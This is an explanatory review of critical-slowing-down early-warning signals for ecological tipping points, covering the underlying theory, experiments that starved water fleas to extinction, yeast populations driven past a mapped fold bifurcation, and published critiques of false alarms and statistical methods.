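# Experimental tests of critical-slowing-down warnings in lakes and laboratory populations

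## Critical slowing down and the statistics that should reveal it

Critical slowing down is the decline of a system's recovery rate towards zero as the system approaches a tipping point. A lake or population that used to recover from a small disturbance within days begins to take weeks. This slower recovery should show up in ordinary monitoring data before the collapse, mainly as larger and longer-lasting fluctuations. Ecologists call such a change in a statistic an early-warning signal. Since 2010 they have tested the idea by deliberately pushing water fleas, yeast, cyanobacteria, protists and whole lakes towards collapse. In the better designs, they left similar populations or lakes alone for comparison.

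These collapses are regime shifts, large and lasting changes of a system from one state to another. In *Rising variance*, Carpenter and Brock (2006) give as examples shifts among vegetation types, the degradation of coral reefs and eutrophication, in which nutrients turn a clear lake murky and full of algae. Carpenter, Foley and Turner explain the lake case in *Eutrophication Thresholds*, a report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Once phosphorus inflow passes a certain level, the sediments recycle enough phosphorus to keep the lake murky even if the inflow then drops. To get clear water back, managers have to cut the inflow to a second, lower threshold. The inflow here is the driver, the outside condition that changes. A tipping point, or bifurcation, is the value of the driver at which the current stable state disappears or loses its stability.

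Carpenter and a colleague tried to calculate where the tipping point lies for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin by fitting a well-studied lake model to 30 years of phosphorus budgets, a record Carpenter and colleagues rank among the best in the world. The fit left only a 3.4% probability that the lake had no thresholds, but the estimates of where they lay were too imprecise for anyone to act on the numbers. Simulations suggested that one could measure a threshold precisely only by crossing it. An indicator that needs no detailed model of the particular lake is appealing for this reason.

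### Two ways for a stable state to end

A common picture of a stable state is a ball at the bottom of a valley. If pushed, the ball rolls back, and it returns faster when the sides are steeper. Another valley, the alternative state, lies over the ridge. In a fold bifurcation, the driver gradually flattens the valley and brings the ridge closer until the valley floor (a stable equilibrium) and the ridge (an unstable one) meet and vanish, and the ball rolls into the neighbouring valley. The textbook ecological case is overgrazing. As grazing pressure rises, plant biomass declines gently up to the fold and then crashes, and it does not recover until grazing falls well below the level that caused the crash. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is why folds are worrying.

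A transcritical bifurcation is gentler. Two equilibria cross and exchange stability, which in most ecological models means that a population shrinks smoothly to extinction. The logistic equation, the simplest model of a population with limited room, shows what happens to the recovery rate:

dn/dt = rn(1 − n/k)

Here n is the number of individuals, r the growth rate at low density and k the carrying capacity, the number at which growth stops. Suppose a population at k is disturbed by a small amount y, so that n = k + y. Substituting gives dy/dt = −ry − ry²/k. The last term is negligible when y is small, which leaves dy/dt ≈ −ry, so the disturbance decays exponentially at rate r. The recovery rate, written λ here, is therefore r. If worsening conditions push r towards zero, λ also goes to zero. Once r is negative, small populations die out and extinction is the stable state. In this model k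 stays fixed as r falls. Adding a steady loss of cn to grazing or harvest is more realistic, because the equilibrium then falls too. It becomes k(1 − c/r), the recovery rate becomes r − c, and both reach zero when c equals r.

Recovery also slows near a fold, and van Nes and Scheffer (2007) explain why in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*. Small disturbances shrink while the equilibrium is stable, but at the bifurcation the equilibrium neither attracts nor repels, so they do not shrink at all. By continuity, recovery must get gradually slower as the system approaches the bifurcation from the stable side.

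The recovery rate approaches zero differently in the two cases, though, which affects how much warning there is. In the harvest model, it falls linearly as c rises. In the standard mathematical form of the fold, which *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) uses, it falls in proportion to the square root of the distance left to the tipping point. When three quarters of that distance is gone, a population heading for a transcritical bifurcation has lost three quarters of its recovery rate, while a system heading for a fold has lost only half and will lose the other half over the remaining quarter.

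Recovery rate and resilience are separate properties, although ecologists have often used "resilience" for both. The recovery rate, or stability, is how fast a system returns after a small push. Resilience is the largest push the system can absorb without moving to another state, the distance from valley floor to ridge. The hope behind the whole programme is that the recovery rate, which one can measure harmlessly, tracks resilience, which one cannot. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, the review that set much of the agenda for the field, illustrate the link with a model that has a stable state at a and an unstable one at b, with b larger:

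dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b)

where γ is a positive constant. Any upward push smaller than b − a dies away, so b − a is the resilience. Linearising around a, as with the logistic equation, gives a recovery rate of γ(b − a). The two fall in exact proportion. In more realistic models the proportion is not exact, but Scheffer and colleagues report that they still fall together, often almost linearly.

### From slow recovery to variance and autocorrelation

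Researchers cannot disturb every lake by a measured amount and time its recovery. But weather, births, deaths and inflows constantly disturb natural systems, and the recovery rate affects how the effects of those disturbances accumulate. A first-order autoregressive model, in which each observation depends on the previous one plus a random shock, describes this relationship precisely.

Let y be the deviation from equilibrium, observed at intervals of Δt. Between observations a deviation shrinks by the factor exp(−λΔt); call this factor φ. At each step a fresh random shock arrives, with standard deviation σ and no relation to earlier shocks. Then:

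next y = φ × (present y) + shock

To find the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive observations, multiply both sides by the present y and average. The shock drops out because it is unrelated to the present y, and what remains is φ times the variance. Dividing by the variance leaves φ itself:

autocorrelation = φ = exp(−λΔt)

For the variance V, square both sides and average. In the long run V is the same at every step, so V = φ²V + σ², which rearranges to:

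V = σ²/(1 − φ²)

As λ goes to zero, φ goes to one and the variance grows without limit. Scheffer and colleagues give the same derivation with the opposite sign for λ. With daily observations and shocks of constant size, three recovery rates give these values:

| Recovery rate λ (per day) | Days for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation φ | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.3σ² | 1.2σ |
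| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.5σ² | 2.3σ |
| 0.02 | 35 | 0.98 | 25.5σ² | 5.0σ |

The statistics are informative at different stages. Autocorrelation rises mostly between the top and middle rows, and by then it is already close to its maximum of 1. Variance more than quadruples between the middle and bottom rows. Its total increase depends on how the shocks are modelled. If they arrive continuously instead of once per observation, the variance is σ²/2λ, where σ now measures the strength of the continuous noise, and it grows 35-fold from top to bottom instead of about 19-fold.

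Unlike autocorrelation, variance in this model depends on the size of the shocks as well as on the recovery rate, which can make it misleading. Suppose the recovery rate drops from 0.7 to 0.1 while the weather turns calmer and the shocks halve. The variance only rises from 1.3 to 1.4 in the old units, even though the recovery rate has fallen sevenfold. Stormier weather can cause the opposite error by raising the variance when the recovery rate hasn't changed. This is why Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, in *Tipping Point Detection and Early-Warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, note that researchers often record variance together with autocorrelation.

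Carpenter and Brock met the same problem in a simulated lake, where phosphorus in the water fluctuated partly because recycling from the sediment was becoming unstable and partly because the inflow was erratic. They predicted each value with a simple time-series model. The standard deviation of the prediction errors rose about a decade before the lake changed state, despite the noisy inflow. A decade would be a generous warning, but the researchers already knew that their model had a tipping point.

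### The rest of the toolkit

Experimenters also use the coefficient of variation, skewness and spectral reddening. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which allows comparison between populations of different sizes. It can mislead in a dwindling population, because it rises whenever the mean falls proportionally faster than the standard deviation, regardless of the recovery rate. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution of observations is. It can grow near a fold because the ridge approaches from one side and the system moves slowly near the ridge, so it lingers there. This mechanism is separate from critical slowing down. Spectral reddening is a shift in variation from fast fluctuations to slow ones, and it captures correlation over spans longer than a single time step.

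Computing a statistic over a whole record gives only one value, but a warning requires a trend. Analysts therefore usually recompute the statistic at every time step over a rolling window, a fixed-length stretch of recent data. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, use windows half as long as the record. They also filter slow trends out of one of their simulated records before computing the statistics. Such choices can change the result. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) points out that averaging over a long window smooths the trend the analyst wants to detect.

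Kendall's tau then summarises the trend. It is the number of pairs of time points in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the statistic rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and about 0 if it has no trend.

An ensemble statistic doesn't need a time window. If an experimenter keeps fifty populations under the same conditions, the variance across all fifty on one day can replace the variance of one population over fifty days. This requires replicates, so it suits laboratory experiments much better than lake studies.

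### What the derivation takes for granted

The algebra above treats λ as constant while the data come in, but the driver is moving, so it has to move slowly. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen require the random shocks to vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system to recover much faster than the driver covers the remaining distance to the tipping point. At λ = 0.02 the recovery time, 1/λ, is 50 days, and an analyst needs data spanning many recovery times to estimate a variance with any confidence. The second requirement eventually fails, because recovery time grows without limit as the system approaches the tipping point. A driver that changes fast enough can also cause a collapse by itself, because the system cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium.

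The shocks must also be small. A large one can push the system into another state while its current state is still strongly stable, so there is no gradual loss of stability to detect. Strong shocks near a fold may also knock the system back and forth between the two states, which ecologists call flickering. Flickering also raises the variance, but the autoregressive model does not describe it.

Sampling has to be frequent relative to recovery. At the three recovery rates in the table, measuring every 30 days instead of daily gives autocorrelations of practically zero, 0.05 and 0.55, so the first sevenfold loss of stability would be undetectable in any realistic record. This requirement is a problem for existing data because, as Dakos and colleagues observe, many monitoring schemes deliberately space their samples to avoid autocorrelation. Measurement error lowers the autocorrelation further.

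The remaining assumption, perhaps the hardest to check, is that the measured variable reflects the loss of stability. A lake has many species and nutrients, and near a tipping point only one combination of them, the slow or critical direction, loses its stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse a variable that mixes the critical direction with an unrelated, stable fluctuation, so that its variance is a weighted sum of their variances. If the unrelated part adds a constant 50σ² to the values in the table, the total variance rises by only 8%, from 51.3σ² to 55.5σ², as λ drops from 0.7 to 0.1, while the variance of the critical direction alone rises fourfold. An analyst who mistakes the mixture for the critical variable will also think that the tipping point is further off than it is.

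If the measured variable has any component along the critical direction, its variance eventually diverges, so on this analysis masking delays the warning rather than preventing it. However, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple ecological models in which the most common signals fail to appear before a catastrophic collapse. They traced this to the direction of the system's eigenvectors, the combinations of variables that each recover at their own rate. They add that the knowledge needed to foresee such a case often comes only after the collapse.

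### Slowing down without a catastrophe

A signal can also appear without a collapse, and the theory is clearer on this point than on collapses that come without a signal. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) varied only the carrying capacity of the vegetation in the overgrazing model. At a carrying capacity of 10, rising grazing leads to a fold and a crash. At 5.2 the decline is steep but continuous. At 2 it is gradual, with no bifurcation at any level of grazing. At each level of grazing, they ran the model with the same sequence of random shocks and computed the standard deviation and autocorrelation from 200 points.

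Both statistics rose in all three cases. In the gradual case, the recovery rate dipped without reaching zero, and the statistics rose less steeply than in the other two. Kéfi and colleagues then tested a transcritical bifurcation and a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady population begins to cycle. The statistics peaked at the tipping point in these cases too. Van Nes and Scheffer had already warned in 2007 that slower recovery need not mean an approaching switch to another state. Kéfi and colleagues wrote to counter what they saw as a widespread misreading of the literature.

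Rising variance and autocorrelation indicate that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not what kind of change is coming or when. Other observations may help identify the kind of change. Before a transcritical bifurcation, a population is visibly declining toward zero, and before a Hopf bifurcation, disturbances set off oscillations that die out. Before a fold, the state of the system often changes too little for anyone to notice. Kéfi and colleagues also argue that the indicators make sense only against a baseline. A variance of 5.5, for example, has to be compared with an earlier value of 1.3 in the same lake, or with a value of 1.3 in a similar lake nearby.

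Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify worse cases than a gentle decline, in which classes of systems always show the signals despite having no critical transition.

### Why old collapses cannot settle the matter

Many researchers have collected records of lakes, fisheries and past climates that collapsed and checked whether the signals came first. Such records give the chance of a signal given a collapse, but a manager looking at a rising variance needs the chance of a collapse given the signal. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of systems collapse, and that the signal precedes 80% of collapses but also appears in 20% of the systems that stay healthy. Of every 1,000 systems, 40 then give a true warning and 190 a false one, so a signal means about a 17% chance of collapse. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not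 provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies this reasoning to honey bee colonies. It tests whether the signals separate colonies that later collapse from those that survive, and concludes that they do not provide actionable warnings.

Selecting records because they end in collapse can also bias the test in a subtler way. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that die out below a threshold, and held conditions constant so that no tipping point was approaching. In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings took the data from before each collapse, computed variance and autocorrelation in rolling windows, and measured the trends with Kendall's tau. Many of the collapsed populations showed markedly stronger upward trends than identical populations that survived.

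This happens because a stable population tends to be pulled back toward equilibrium, so one that crosses the threshold by chance must do so quickly, through a run of losses. Such a run looks like high autocorrelation, and it inflates the variance because it strays far from the mean. Neither effect comes from slow recovery. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold to the same data gave false alarms in none of the 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings do not call that method immune to them. Researchers cannot simply trim the misleading stretch from a real record, because nobody knows where it begins, and in a system that really is approaching a fold, trimming would remove part of the true signal.

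Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which populations deteriorate, knows how the driver changed, and keeps every replicate in the analysis whether or not it collapsed. Populations kept under constant conditions show how often the signal appears by chance. In a commentary on the 2012 yeast experiment *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Kardar recommends microbes because they reproduce quickly enough to give good records in a short time, and because running many replicates side by side shows how much an indicator varies between populations treated the same way. He also notes that laboratory cultures lack the fluctuating environment and the ties to many other species that natural populations have.

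## Water fleas driven to extinction by a shrinking food supply

In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) starved thirty laboratory populations of *Daphnia magna* to extinction and kept thirty more on constant food for comparison. *Daphnia magna* is a water flea a few millimetres long that can reproduce without mating. They counted every population weekly. From day 154, they cut the treated populations' food by 25% about once a month, so four cuts left just under a third of the original ration. The treated populations lasted 297 days on average, and the last one died out on day 416, while the control group persisted.

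In the University of Georgia's press release, *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*, Drake called this the first experimental demonstration of critical slowing down in a biological system. He said that earlier claims had mostly been explanations after the fact, without clear controls.

Each population lived in two connected chambers. *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations* (Drake and Griffen, 2013) describes similar vessels from a related experiment. These were flat plastic boxes with compartments joined by 2 mm holes, through which about 23% of juveniles but only 3% of small adults moved each day. The experimenters fed the animals dead blue-green algae, so the food supply depended only on how much they added. Live algae would have grown back or been grazed down depending on the number of water fleas.

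### Finding the tipping point after the fact

The tipping point in this experiment is a transcritical bifurcation. It occurs at the ration where births can no longer replace deaths even in an uncrowded population. Drake and Griffen did not know that ration beforehand, so they estimated when the treated populations reached it from realized growth rates, which are the rates observed between counts. A fall from 40 animals to 30 in a week, for example, is a growth rate of ln(30/40), or −0.29 per week. They concluded that the populations probably crossed the tipping point at about day 271, and no later than day 316.

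Realized growth is only an indirect guide to the tipping point. Each food cut lowers the number of animals that the vessel can support, so the population shrinks towards the new level even if it could persist there, and growth can turn negative before the tipping point. A population can also outlast the tipping point for a while, because adults go on living after they have stopped replacing themselves. The two estimates of the tipping point are 45 days apart, or about three generations, and the average extinction time falls between them. If the later date is right, the average treated population died out before its food became too scarce to sustain one. That is possible, since small populations also die out by chance, but the data give only a rough date for the tipping point that the signals are supposed to precede. In the yeast experiments of the next section, by contrast, the researchers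 mapped the fold before they tested any indicator.

### Four statistics from thirty populations

Drake and Griffen had thirty replicate populations in each group, so they could use ensemble statistics, which are computed across replicates. For each week, they calculated the coefficient of variation and the skewness of the thirty counts. For the autocorrelation, they paired each population's count with its previous count and computed the correlation across the pairs. For the spatial correlation, they paired the counts from each population's two chambers instead.

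The coefficient of variation, autocorrelation, skewness and spatial correlation should all rise as recovery slows. The first two rise for the same reasons as in a single series. Skewness rises because counts cannot fall below zero, so when the average is low and the spread is wide, the distribution develops a long upper tail. Spatial correlation rises because slower recovery within each chamber gives the animals moving between the two chambers more time to even out the differences.

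Autocorrelation measured across the ensemble can be high even when recovery is fast. If some vessels are better places to live, the same populations will be above average every week, which raises the correlation. This would also happen in the control populations, which is one reason to compare the treated populations with them.

Drake and Griffen found evidence of the approaching bifurcation in all four statistics, stronger in some than in others. The populations on constant food did not show these patterns.

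### Two composite indices and two baselines

Drake and Griffen also combined the statistics into two composite indices, W1 and W2. A coefficient of variation and a correlation are on different scales, so adding their raw values makes little sense. The usual solution is to express each statistic as a number of standard deviations above or below a reference value. W1 compares the treated populations with the controls, while W2 uses only the treated populations.

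W1 crossed two standard deviations about 110 days, or eight generations, before the estimated tipping point. W2 did less well because transients distorted it early in the experiment. These are temporary swings that die out as a new laboratory population settles. A few founders with plenty of food and space produce a burst of young, the young crowd one another, and the next burst comes when they mature. In one vessel from the 2013 experiment, births peaked around days 21, 35, 56 and 84. Such swings change the variance and autocorrelation even when the food supply is constant.

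This can hide a real signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treated populations' coefficient of variation swings widely during the first months, so that its long-run average is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. It then settles at 0.3 and climbs to 0.5 when the food runs short. Compared with the treated populations' own history, 0.5 is half a standard deviation below average. If the controls on the same date average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.5 is four standard deviations above them. The controls went through the same transients at the same age, so comparing against them removes most of the problem.

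Drake and Griffen concluded that reliable data from before the deterioration are important. Their populations had 154 days of such data, or about eleven generations. In a study of a related species, *Daphnia pulicaria*, the original experimenters discarded the first 140 days as transient, and Ferguson and Ponciano (2014), in *Predicting the process of extinction in experimental microcosms*, did the same when they reanalysed the data. By that standard, Drake and Griffen had only two weeks of settled baseline. The species and conditions differ, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that an index without controls had little baseline data to draw on. Someone who starts monitoring a wild population after it has begun to decline has no earlier baseline.

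### What the index may have responded to

If the tipping point came on day 271, the 110-day warning began on day 161, one week after the first food cut. A week is about half a generation, which leaves little time for slower recovery to increase the differences between populations. The warning could instead reflect an immediate reaction to the cut, for instance if some populations stopped breeding before others. If the tipping point came on day 316, a 110-day warning would have begun on day 206, which is more consistent with gradual slowing. The uncertainty about the tipping point therefore affects the interpretation of the warning as well as its length.

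The controls do not rule out population size as an alternative explanation. They had constant food and kept their numbers up, so the treated populations differed from them in size as well as stability. Ferguson and Ponciano split the variance of the next count into two parts. Environmental variation affects all individuals together and contributes a variance proportional to the square of the population size. Demographic variation comes from chance in individual births and deaths, and in the simplest case its variance is proportional to the population size. The demographic standard deviation is then proportional to √n, where n is the number of animals, so the corresponding coefficient of variation is proportional to 1/√n. A drop from 100 animals to 25 doubles this coefficient even if the recovery rate stays the same.

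A population would be expected to decline as its food supply shrinks. Drake and Griffen emphasised a change in average population size, but Boettiger (2011), in *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems*, an entry in his online laboratory notebook, objected that the average should stay constant before a transcritical bifurcation if only the growth rate r falls in the logistic equation. The objection is right for that version of the equation, but less food plausibly lowers the carrying capacity as well. A falling average is therefore compatible with the theory, as it is in the harvest model, though it makes the coefficient of variation harder to interpret. Keeping extra populations permanently on each reduced ration would not be enough to separate the effects of small size from those of lower stability, because those populations would also be both smaller and less stable. An experimenter would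 also need equally small populations on ample food, for example in smaller vessels.

The smoothness of the transition also limits the result. Cerini (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, lists Drake and Griffen's work among attempts to forecast a smooth transcritical bifurcation and describes the available forecasting tools as highly variable in reliability. Since the decline is visible in the counts, an index is useful to a manager only if it warns earlier, or with fewer errors, than the counts do. The experiment also provides little evidence about fold bifurcations, where a separate warning would be most useful.

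None of this undermines the basic finding that deteriorating populations behaved differently from healthy ones before they died out. In *Foreseeing tipping points*, a commentary published with the paper, Scheffer (2010) took the finding as experimental support for generic indicators. Drake said, "We have shown that CSD [critical slowing down] can happen in populations," but cautioned that the real world is a lot noisier than the laboratory.

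### One population instead of thirty

A manager usually has only one population, so cannot compute an ensemble statistic. Drake and Griffen partly addressed this problem by analysing each of their populations separately, and they considered the evidence in individual populations strong. Boettiger came to a much less favourable view after reading the paper's supplement, which lists how often each statistic classified single populations correctly.

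According to his notes, the single-population analysis covered the 16 weekly counts between the first food cut and the estimated tipping point, with a rolling window of eight counts. Only nine windows fit in that period, and each shares seven of its eight counts with the next, so the trend is based on very little independent information. Any increase or local maximum during this period counted as a warning. Even under this lenient rule, almost all the single populations were classified as giving no warning. The coefficient of variation detected about two in three of the collapsing ones, and the other statistics did worse than chance.

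Boettiger also criticised Drake and Griffen's decision to analyse the raw counts instead of first removing slow trends. They had tried both and kept the raw counts because these gave more correct classifications. Boettiger accepted this as a way to find the method's best possible performance, but considered it poor statistical practice, since a manager does not know the correct classifications and cannot use them to choose a method. A manager could not choose the same period to analyse either, because it ends at a tipping point that the experimenters estimated after the collapse. Boettiger noted that they did not allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

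In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings then measured the error rates for one of the treated populations, labelled H6. They chose H6 because its variance rose during the 16 counts, which should have made it a favourable case. They fitted two models to the counts, one with constant stability and one in which the population steadily approaches a fold. They then simulated 500 new records of the same length from each model and measured the trend in each record's variance with Kendall's tau.

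The trends from the two sets of records overlapped almost completely. With the alarm threshold set so that 5% of the stable records gave a false alarm, rising variance detected 5% of the approaching collapses, no better than chance. At a threshold that detected 90% of the collapses, it gave false alarms in 81% of the stable records. Boettiger and Hastings also tested a likelihood method, which fits both models to a record and measures how much better the deteriorating one explains it. This method detected 34% of collapses at the 5% false-alarm rate, and 90% at a false-alarm rate of 35%.

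These figures come from simulations of a fold bifurcation, but the water fleas went through a transcritical bifurcation, so the figures are not the original experiment's error rates. They do show how little one can learn from 16 counts, even when the simulated populations behave just as the theory assumes. The thirty control populations provide a more direct check on false alarms. Boettiger suggested using the treated and control groups instead of simulated data, and Drake and Griffen have since made their data and code public.

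A later experiment on the same species shows why such a check is needed. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (2025) followed *Daphnia magna* populations exposed to a parasite that spreads only when the water is warm enough. Warming pushed some populations past a tipping point into an epidemic, while others stayed too cool for one. Warning signals were nearly as common in the cool populations as in those approaching an epidemic.

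## Yeast populations with a measured tipping point

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, located their tipping point before testing the indicators, whereas Drake and Griffen had to estimate theirs after the water fleas had died. Dai's team used budding yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. In the right conditions, yeast populations collapse abruptly through a fold bifurcation, which the water flea populations did not do.

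### Why yeast in sucrose can collapse

A yeast cell living on sucrose has to split it into glucose and fructose with an enzyme called invertase. The cell secretes invertase into the space between its membrane and its wall, and about 99% of the sugar released there drifts away before the cell can absorb it. Cells in a dense culture therefore live largely on sugar released by their neighbours, while in a sparse culture most of that sugar is lost. Dai and colleagues found that growth per cell was about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Growth slows again at high densities because the cells compete for food.

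Ecologists call this benefit of higher population density an Allee effect. It produces a tipping point only if sparse populations shrink, and yeast in fresh sucrose medium grows even when sparse. The experimenters therefore added mortality by moving a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium once a day and discarding the rest. The driver is the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, one cell in 750 is transferred, and the population has to multiply 750-fold by the next day to maintain its size.

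Dai and colleagues describe a day's growth with a two-phase model, and Boettiger lists its parameter values in *Dai Model*, another entry in his online notebook. Of the 23 hours between transfers, the cells spend the first 2.97 without growing. They then grow at 0.309 per hour until they reach 276 cells per microlitre. Above that density the rate is 0.439 per hour, falling towards zero as the culture fills up at 176,000 cells per microlitre. A culture so sparse that it stays in the slow phase all day multiplies by:

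exp(0.309 × 20.03) ≈ 490

Below a dilution factor of about 490, then, even a few cells can rebuild the population. Above it, a sparse culture loses more at each transfer than it regrows in a day, while a denser one spends more of the day in the fast phase and can still keep up. Extinction and a dense population are now both stable, and an unstable density separates them. Solving the model for the densities that exactly replace themselves each day gives these values:

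| Dilution factor | Stable density (cells/µl) | Unstable density (cells/µl) | Loss needed to cause collapse | Autocorrelation from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 153,000 | 1,200 | 99% | 0.18 |
| 1,400 | 113,000 | 11,400 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 1,700 | 81,000 | 28,000 | 65% | 0.77 |
| 1,800 | 52,000 | 52,000 | none | 1.00 |

The two densities meet at the fold, just below 1,800. Resilience and recovery rate decline together toward the fold, as expected from the theory.

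Boettiger was surprised that the model has a built-in threshold at 276 cells per microlitre. He expected that modelling the shared sugar explicitly would give a smoother relation between growth and density. His objection to the model's form does not affect the case for a tipping point in the real cultures, because Dai and colleagues measured both densities directly.

### Mapping the fold

Dai and colleagues started cultures at a wide range of densities and diluted them daily by the same factor for about a week. Cultures that began below a critical density died out, and those that began above it converged on a common, stable density. Some replicates that started very near the critical density survived and others died out. To find both densities precisely, they divided each day's density by the previous day's and plotted this ratio against the previous day's density. The population replaces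 itself where the ratio equals 1. As density increases, the ratio rises through 1 at the critical density, which is unstable, and falls back through 1 at the stable density.

Repeating this at eight dilution factors gave an experimental bifurcation diagram, a plot of the stable and unstable densities against the dilution factor. At a factor of 250, the populations always reached a stable density. From 500 to 1,600, they could either reach a stable density or collapse, and the lower end of this range agreed well with the model's limit of 490. At higher factors, every population collapsed.

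The exact position of the fold is less certain than its existence. Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, rebuilt the system at the University of Michigan. Their populations survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and a version of the two-phase model fitted to their data put the fold at about 1,505. They explain that fixed points near the fold are hard to measure because the signal-to-noise ratio is lowest there and the cultures take longest to settle. Using only recoveries at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, they extrapolated to a fold at 1,582, which is also between 1,400 and 1,600.

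### One day of salt

Dai and colleagues tested resilience separately from the fluctuations. They let populations settle for four days at dilution factors of 250, 500, 750 and 825, and on the fifth day added 30 grams of sodium chloride per litre. Populations at the lower factors recovered once the salt was gone. The shock pushed populations at the higher factors below the unstable density, and they went extinct.

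All four factors are far from the fold. A population at 825 was only about halfway to it and would have survived indefinitely without the salt, yet one day of salt killed it. The fluctuations only began to grow substantially at a factor of around 1,000, so a manager who waited for that rise would have acted too late for a shock of this strength. The experimenters chose that strength, however, and a milder shock would have become fatal only closer to the fold. The test confirms that resilience shrinks as the driver increases, but it does not establish how much danger a given level of variance indicates.

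### Which indicators rose

To measure the indicators, Dai and colleagues used at least 46 replicate populations at each dilution factor. Once the populations reached the stable density, the team tracked them for five days and subtracted each day's average across the replicates. They then computed ensemble statistics from the remaining deviations from equilibrium.

As the populations approached the fold, the standard deviation more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation rose more than fourfold because the mean also fell. A falling mean made the coefficient of variation hard to interpret in the water flea experiment, but dividing by the mean is easier to defend here. If the main disturbance is error in the daily dilution, as assumed in Boettiger's version of the model, its size scales with the population. A 15% error in transferring 150,000 cells is three times as large as a 15% error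 in transferring 50,000. The raw standard deviation would then understate the loss of stability because the shocks shrink as the population falls, and the coefficient of variation would correct for this.

Dai and colleagues also measured the autocorrelation time, the typical time over which deviations stay correlated. If the lag-1 autocorrelation is φ and the observations are a day apart, this time is −1/ln φ days. It rose from less than two days to more than a week, as φ rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Most of the increase came at dilution factors above 1,200. The return time, which they estimated by fitting an exponential curve to populations approaching equilibrium, also clearly increased. In theory the two times are equal, so measuring the return time checked the same quantity with a different kind of data.

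Skewness showed no systematic change, although theorists had expected it to grow near a fold. Dai and colleagues simulated their yeast model and gave two reasons for this. Their sample was too small to detect a change, and in the model both sides of the valley flatten as dilution increases, which reduces the magnitude of the skewness. The second problem is more serious because a larger experiment would not have solved it.

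Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, reanalysed the public data to measure how early each statistic differed significantly from its value far from the fold. At a strict significance level of 0.01, variance first differed at a dilution factor of 1,133, and entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, at 1,000. Autocorrelation first dropped, then rose sharply just before the threshold. A combination of entropy and the coefficient of variation differed at 750, but this result needs confirming on new populations because Proverbio and colleagues tried the pair after seeing how well the coefficient of variation had done in the same data.

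### What a measured tipping point buys

Dai and colleagues pointed out that no earlier study had shown warning signals before an experimentally mapped fold in a living system. An earlier experiment on cyanobacteria, for example, had relied on a fold predicted by a model. With a mapped fold, researchers can tell how far each population was from the fold when an indicator rose, and can rule out the objection that the collapse was of some other kind. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) still uses the 2012 data as its biological example of a slow approach to a bifurcation.

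However, the populations in the indicator test were not moved toward the fold. Each stayed at one dilution factor throughout, so "before the fold" means "at a lower dilution factor", not "earlier". The theory requires a driver that changes slowly, and a constant dilution factor fully meets that requirement. It also meant that nobody had to decide whether to raise an alarm as a population deteriorated. Dai and colleagues set no alarm threshold and reported no false-alarm rate.

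Near the fold, the autocorrelation time was longer than the five days of observation, so a single population would have provided almost no information about its own recovery, but the 46 replicates together provided enough.

The cultures also were not exposed to weather and contained no other species. The same laboratory later used sucrose and salt as alternative drivers and linked yeast populations in space. It also added a second strain, which strongly affected which signals appeared.

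### Producers and freeloaders

The second strain lacks the gene for invertase and lives on sugar that the producers release. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics*, had already studied such mixtures. The two strains coexist, with the second making up about 90% of the cells. When the researchers suddenly diluted the cultures much more heavily, all the pure producer populations survived, but only one in six mixed populations did, as MIT News reported in *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*.

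Freeloaders do not take over completely because a producer keeps about 1% of the sugar it makes, which is a considerable advantage when producers are rare. For this reason, *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* questions whether invertase production should be called cooperation. The tipping point requires only that producers grow faster in denser cultures, whatever invertase production is called.

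Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, looked for warning signals in the mixed cultures. They grew about 20 replicates at each of six dilution factors for nine days, and gave each strain its own fluorescent colour so that they could count the two separately. The tipping point lay near a dilution factor of 2,000, and every population died out at 2,200 or more. The pure cultures collapsed beyond 1,600, but the protocols differed, so the higher figure does not mean that freeloaders make yeast hardier. In the two-phase model, the extra half-hour of growth that Chen and colleagues allowed each day raises the fold by about 17% on its own.

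As dilution increased, the freeloaders declined, so the producers faced less competition and became more numerous, peaking close to the tipping point. Anyone counting only producers would have seen a thriving population right up to the collapse.

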